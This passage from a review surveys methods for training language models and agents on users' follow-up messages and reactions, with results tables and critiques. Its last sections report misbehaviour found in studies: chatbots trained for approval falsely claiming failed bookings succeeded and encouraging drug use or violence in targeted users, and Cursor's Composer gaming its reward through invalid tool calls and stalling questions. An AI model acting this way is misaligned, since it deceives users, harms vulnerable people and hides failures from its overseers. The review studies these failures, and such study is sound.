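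They say filtering is needed because conversations are noisy, with poor prompts, harmful feedback, feedback that contradicts earlier requests, and wishes out of line with common expectations. Filtering out unusual wishes fits awkwardly with personalisation, since a personalised assistant should be able to meet them. The broad definition of feedback must also add to the need for filtering. If a user asks about hoods and then moves on to social classes, rewriting the first answer to include social classes may make it a worse answer to the first question.

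So a follow-up message, taken literally, was a poor guide to how the earlier reply should change. The filter may have helped by finding the follow-ups that did point to a better reply, but it may also have supplied much of the signal itself. Two replies that the same model writes to the same request differ mostly by chance, but training on replies written from scratch still raised the overall score by 13.8 points. That improvement most likely came from using the filter to select the higher-scoring reply. Testing replies written from scratch without the filter would help separate the two explanations, but Jin and colleagues don't report such a test or how many pairs the filters removed.

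### Preference pairs, and many users instead of a few

Jin and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the preferred replies without showing it the rejected ones. This supervised fine-tuning did worse than preference tuning for both methods, on the WildChat test and on the benchmarks. Their explanation matches Lambert's point that good examples alone don't show a model what to avoid. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for their rewrites, which might explain some of the difference between the two studies.

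In another test, they replaced the 1,268 users, who had each contributed a few interactions, with 10 users who had each contributed many. The dataset stayed the same size, but the results were worse. Peng and colleagues similarly found that more users helped when they trained a reward model. This makes sense, because ten people's habits and topics would be a narrow basis for a general assistant. The test set also consisted of 100 different users, which favored training data from a wider range of people.

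### Simulated complaints about mathematics

Jin and colleagues had no collection of real conversations for harder reasoning, so they simulated them. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. A simulated user then pointed to the first wrong step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Llama rewrote the solutions using these comments and was trained on the pairs of original and rewritten solutions, without personas.

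The model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains of 3.9 to 6.8 points on individual benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks covered science and general knowledge as well as mathematics. Jin and colleagues describe the comments as lightweight, realistic feedback because they don't include the right answer. But each comment relies on a human annotator who had checked the solution step by step, and it always points to a real error, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants seldom pointed out errors. The reasoning test also didn't include a model trained on solutions rewritten without the comments, so it's unclear how much the comments helped.

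### Who judged the replies

No WildChat user, or anyone else with a request of their own, saw a reply from the trained models. The main scores come from o3, which used a persona summarizing the user's history to guess what that user would like. When the tested model also had a persona, it was written from the same history with the same instructions, so a high score mainly shows that the model followed a summary like the judge's. The held-out conversations included users' real reactions to ChatGPT's replies, which could have been used to check o3's guesses, but the judge didn't see them.

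Ten people also each compared replies on 50 randomly chosen turns, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases, and the one trained on persona-based rewards in 74.0%. They too were standing in for WildChat users. Their preferences are good evidence that the training improved Llama. However, they did not compare the trained models with the versions that ignored users' feedback, so only o3's judgments are evidence that the feedback mattered.

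Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a chatbot that keeps learning from its conversations while people use it, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments used a fixed set of old logs.

### Follow-up messages compared with private thoughts

Jin later led *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,058 people, recruited through Prolific, why they sent their messages and what they thought of each reply. Each person chatted with one of 20 language models about two tasks of their own choosing and answered in private notes that the chatbot couldn't see.

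Most of the notes about replies (72.2%) were plainly positive. A language model rated how much of each note also appeared in the user's next message, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). The average was 2.00, or minimal overlap. When three leading models guessed the notes from the conversation, usually including the next message, their guesses averaged only 2.54 on a similar scale.

*ThoughtTrace* then repeated the rewriting experiment. GPT-5.4 rewrote unsatisfactory replies, guided by either the user's next message or the private note, and Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the pairs. The table shows the trained model's win rates on Arena-Hard.

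| Rewrites guided by | Pairs | Win rate | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| Next messages in WildChat | 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| Next messages in *ThoughtTrace* | 450 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Private notes in *ThoughtTrace* | 1,000 | 47.9 | 48.1 |

The notes and the next messages came from the same 1,985 conversations, but the notes yielded more than twice as many usable cases of dissatisfaction. Some of the difference probably comes from users who kept complaints to themselves during the chat, as many of Kim and colleagues' participants did. The team acknowledges that asking for notes may also have prompted criticism that people would not otherwise have thought of.

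After the adjustment for style, the notes beat next messages by 4.5 points. That lead could come from their content or from the larger number of pairs. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, since 450 pairs from *ThoughtTrace* did slightly better than 1,000 from WildChat. The much larger improvement from no training to any training is probably due in large part to GPT-5.4, which writes far better than the model being trained. The *ThoughtTrace* comparison can't show how much, because it has no control like Liu and colleagues' replies written from scratch.

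## Learning from the follow-up message without a separate reward label

Jin and colleagues needed a model to label users' messages, a second reply to compare with the first, and filters to discard bad pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use none of these in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method takes a logged reply and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had already seen the user's next message. Training then makes the tokens that fit the message more likely and the others less likely.

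Two other methods from 2026 train agents, which are language models that use tools such as files, terminals or booking systems. One learns from a user's reactions during live use, and the other credits each reaction to the work the agent did just before it.

### Scoring a reply in hindsight

In the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The chatbot answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

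The model then receives the original request again, with a note that contains the complaint and tells the model to use it as a guide. It doesn't write a new reply. It only calculates the probability of each token in the old one. With $c$ for the conversation history, $x_i$ for token $i$ of the reply, $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it and $u$ for the next user message, the signal for each token is

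$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(x_i \mid c, u, x_{<i})}{\pi(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})}.$$

Here are some invented probabilities for the example:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| The comma | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| "water" | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

The comma gets the strongest penalty because the reply broke the instruction there. Some explanation has to follow the comma, so "water" gets only a small penalty. Training lowers the probability of the comma after "YES", which makes the model more likely to end the reply there. A "bad" label on the whole reply would also have penalized the correct "YES".

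The same training can be described as distillation, which means teaching one model to match another's probabilities. Here the teacher is the same model with the complaint in its prompt, and training minimises

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid c, u, x_{<i})\big),$$

where the bar means that the teacher stays fixed during each update. When the model wrote the replies itself, both descriptions lead to the same update on average.

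A follow-up that changes the subject should do little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the signals for 24 conversations, some with relevant follow-ups and some without. When a user asked for an email and then for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large penalties. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout. This is encouraging because GPT-5.1 misclassified a similar change of subject as dissatisfaction in the test by Saito and colleagues. But the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and unrelated messages sometimes produced a weak positive signal.

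The method gets no signal when a user doesn't send another message, so it would have learned nothing from the nearly one third of conversations in Saito and colleagues' data that ended right after a disappointing reply.

### When the signal would match the user's reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises a reward that the user never states. They assume that users choose their next message according to how much they value where it leads:

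$$p(u \mid c, x) = \frac{p(u \mid c)\, e^{r(c,x,u)}}{Z(c,x)}.$$

Here $r(c,x,u)$ is the user's hidden reward for reply $x$ followed by message $u$, and $Z(c,x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward for a reply, $r(c,x)$, is the average over the messages that might follow it. They also assume that the model uses the message as Bayes' rule would:

$$\pi(x \mid c, u) = \frac{\pi(x \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, x)}{p(u \mid c)}.$$

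Putting the two together, the average signal for a whole reply is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\log \frac{\pi(x \mid c, u)}{\pi(x \mid c)}\right] = r(c,x) - \log Z(c,x).$$

They call this model of users and chatbots highly stylised, and its second assumption gives the wrong answer in their own example. Suppose the chatbot answers with a bare "YES" half the time and adds an explanation the other half. Users complain after 90% of the explanations and 1% of the bare answers. By Bayes' rule, a reply that draws a complaint is about 99% likely to have contained an explanation. The signal for the explanation would therefore be $\log(0.99/0.5) \approx +0.68$, and training would reinforce the reply that annoyed the user.

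The method works in practice because the note is an instruction to act on the complaint, so the model doesn't infer which reply caused the complaint. $Z(c,x)$ also depends on the reply, so the reply with the highest signal may not have the highest reward, and the support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 examples from the roughly 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that contain a follow-up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the data was off-policy. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they kept the original replies, so each complaint is still about the reply that caused it. The drawback is that some of the training concerns wording that the model being trained would rarely have used.

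The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Both Arena-Hard columns use the second version of that benchmark.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
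| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference tuning | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval and IFEval scores rose for all four models, but mostly by small amounts, and the paper reports no margins of error for these benchmarks. The largest gain, 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, came with a loss of 1.2 points on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The researchers also used Qwen3-4B to choose the learning rate, after trying four values.

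GPT-4o selected the conversations in WildFeedback for signs of feedback. The method needs no reward label during training, but its best results depend on that earlier labelling. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, AlpacaEval rose to 50.7 and IFEval to 84.5, about half the earlier gains. The score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether the gains came from imitating ChatGPT by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the replies in WildFeedback. AlpacaEval fell from 37.9 to 18.9, IFEval from 81.9 to 73.2 and MMLU-Pro from 58.1 to 51.2, so simple imitation can't explain the improvement. A stricter control would have paired each reply with a message from a different conversation. If the scores had still risen, the content of users' messages could not have been the cause.

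As with the rewriting methods, one user's taste can affect everyone. Training on a single request for a formal email makes the model less likely to write informal emails for other users too.

### Adapting to simulated users

A model that learns from only one person should learn that person's tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on a summarising task. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, and also judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. The trained model matched and sometimes beat a version whose prompt described the user's tastes. When the researchers reversed those tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

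In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible user preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. These included a dislike of emojis and of filler praise such as "Good question." The model kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and judged the replies in this test because smaller models were too unreliable.

The simulated users were much easier to learn from than real ones because they were instructed to comment only on how well the reply matched their preferences. Every next message was therefore clear feedback on the last reply, like the complaints that FITS workers had to write. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual accuracy.

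### OpenClaw-RL: votes and hints during live use

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent while people use it. Their framework works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The framework's developers are at Princeton University and have no direct connection to the OpenClaw team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

After each step, a judge model reads the agent's action and the response to it, which may be a user message or tool output, and votes +1, 0 or −1. If the response contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. For example, it would write a hint for "you should have checked the file first" but only vote on "Thanks, looks good."

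Training combines the votes with a signal like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the model sees the hint instead of the user's own words. Some hints change the model's probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore write three hints and keep the one that best preserves the model's list of likely next tokens. They also limit the change in any token's log probability to between −1 and 1, so the comma's −1.39 would become −1.

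Wang and colleagues tested this with three users simulated by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. The agent ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. The user never stated a preference in the first message of a session. They counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row. The table gives the averages over the three users, from five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store what they learn in an external memory and leave the model unchanged.

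| Method | Sessions when the users share one model | Sessions with a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints together did better than either alone. Learning from hints alone was slow, perhaps because many messages contain no correction. But when each user had their own model, as with a personal assistant, training had no clear advantage over keeping notes. For the student, the note-keeping system Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions and training needed 19.2. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike training, memory takes up space in every later prompt. However, their training set-up used eight graphics processors.

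The preferences were also simple to check. A reply failed the student's check if it contained bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers, and it failed the teaching assistant's if it was shorter than 100 tokens. The results show that an agent can quickly learn a style from reactions, but they don't show that it learns to do better work.

### Crediting a reaction to the work before it

An agent may send several messages and use several tools before the user writes again. The usual training reward comes only at the end, when a program checks whether the task succeeded, and gives every step the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, which instead uses each user message to judge everything the agent did since the previous user message.

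A reaction scores +1 if the user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for. It scores −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes the goal, and 0 if the message is vague. The agent attempts each task several times, and the method compares reactions at the same point in different attempts. For the stretch of work $q$ in attempt $k$, the credit is

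$$A_{k,q} = \frac{R_k - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \lambda\,\frac{f_{k,q} - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

$R_k$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_{k,q}$ is the score of the reaction. Each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is the mean and standard deviation across the attempts, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. (A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.)

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so the first term is +1 for those and −1 for the others. After the second stretch of work, three users react well and one objects, which gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The second term is then about +0.29 for the good reactions and −0.87 for the objection. If the objection came in an attempt that succeeded, that stretch gets a credit of 0.13 instead of 1. Training then does little to reinforce the part the user objected to, even though the attempt still counts as a success.

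Zhao and colleagues trained agents on airline and shop customer service and tested them on nine sets of tasks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three training runs, with the two telecom sets separated from the rest.

| Agent and training | All nine sets | Two telecom sets | Other seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, final result only | 34.7 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
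| 8 billion parameters, with reactions | 40.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 |
| 14 billion parameters, final result only | 42.5 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, with reactions | 52.7 | 83.2 | 44.0 |

(The last two columns are averages of the published scores for each set.)

Almost all of the larger agent's gain came from telecom. Zhao and colleagues explain that telecom users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message shows whether the agent's instructions worked. When the work happens inside a booking system, the user often can't see whether it was right. The larger agent did worse on two of the three sets of shop tasks, despite training on such tasks.

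They also ran the control that Kleine Buening and colleagues lacked, using the smaller agent and one run per condition. Training on correctly placed reactions gave an average of 39.4%, against 34.7% for training on the final result alone. The average was 33.9% when each reaction was moved to the neighbouring stretch of work, 32.7% with random scores and 15.1% with reversed scores. So both the content and the timing of the reactions seem to matter.

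However, a language model played the users, and the scores came from the strategy it privately recorded with each message, such as "challenge the solution", rather than from the message itself. With real users, a classifier would have to infer the strategy from the text, which would introduce errors that the experiment avoided. Zhao and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Zhang replayed agents' decisions in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, with different choices at each step to see which steps changed the outcome. Three kinds of signal that developers use to credit single steps did no better than chance at identifying those steps. One was a judge model's scores. Another was a log ratio like the one in the hindsight method, but it compares probabilities with and without knowledge of the outcome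 instead of a user's message. ALFWorld has no user giving feedback, so the result may not apply to conversations.

### When users reward harmful replies

None of these methods can determine whether a user is right to be pleased with a reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning from follow-ups may encourage evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that users could deliberately steer a model that keeps adapting to them. Their signal does not distinguish honest feedback from an attack. They suggest adding principles for interpreting the user's message to the note that contains it, but they don't test this. Wang and colleagues also warn of poisoned feedback, and that a model trained on one person may store private information. Their simulated student already had a questionable goal, homework that hid its use of AI, and the agent learned to provide it.

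Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model is trained to win users' approval. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

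In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

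Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population, since not everyone would reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users gave harmful ratings, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but harmful behaviour persisted even when these examples made up 75% of it. When they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

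The researchers designed these settings to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the feedback is unrealistic for many users. Their results show that a model can learn to find and exploit users who give such feedback, but not how common those users are. The study used explicit ratings, so it did not test next messages. The booking problem would probably remain with next messages, because a user who believes a false confirmation will write "Great, thanks!", which gives no sign that the confirmation was false.

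### Training on reactions in a live product

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns from real shopping sessions to give a higher rank to the item the customer finally bought, and to improve each reply using the preferences in the customer's next message. A purchase gives some independent evidence that the recommendations were useful.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, trains its coding model Composer on people's reactions to the live product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from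 the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues prefer real people to simulated users because a simulation always differs from the people it imitates, and those differences would affect the training.

In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor detects a dissatisfied message, and they report no margins of error. Shorter waits could also explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages. How often edits remain in the code is a useful second measure because it depends on what users did with the code.

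Cursor also reports two cases in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. In one, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not earn a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Pang and colleagues' scorers also gave higher scores to replies that asked for information, though for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues' scores could create a similar incentive, because an agent earns +1 when a user answers its question, whether or not it needed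 to ask. Their reward for finishing the task limits this incentive.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to hide in a live product, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is reasonable for code that fails to run, but less convincing for faults that users can't see, such as the false bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

An earlier Cursor system, which suggests code as people type, learned from whether they accepted its suggestions. According to ZenML, training reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

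At the time of the report, Composer usually received a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they will work alone for several hours, so users will react less often but will be judging a finished result. Each reaction will then apply to many more steps, which makes it harder to tell which of them prompted it.
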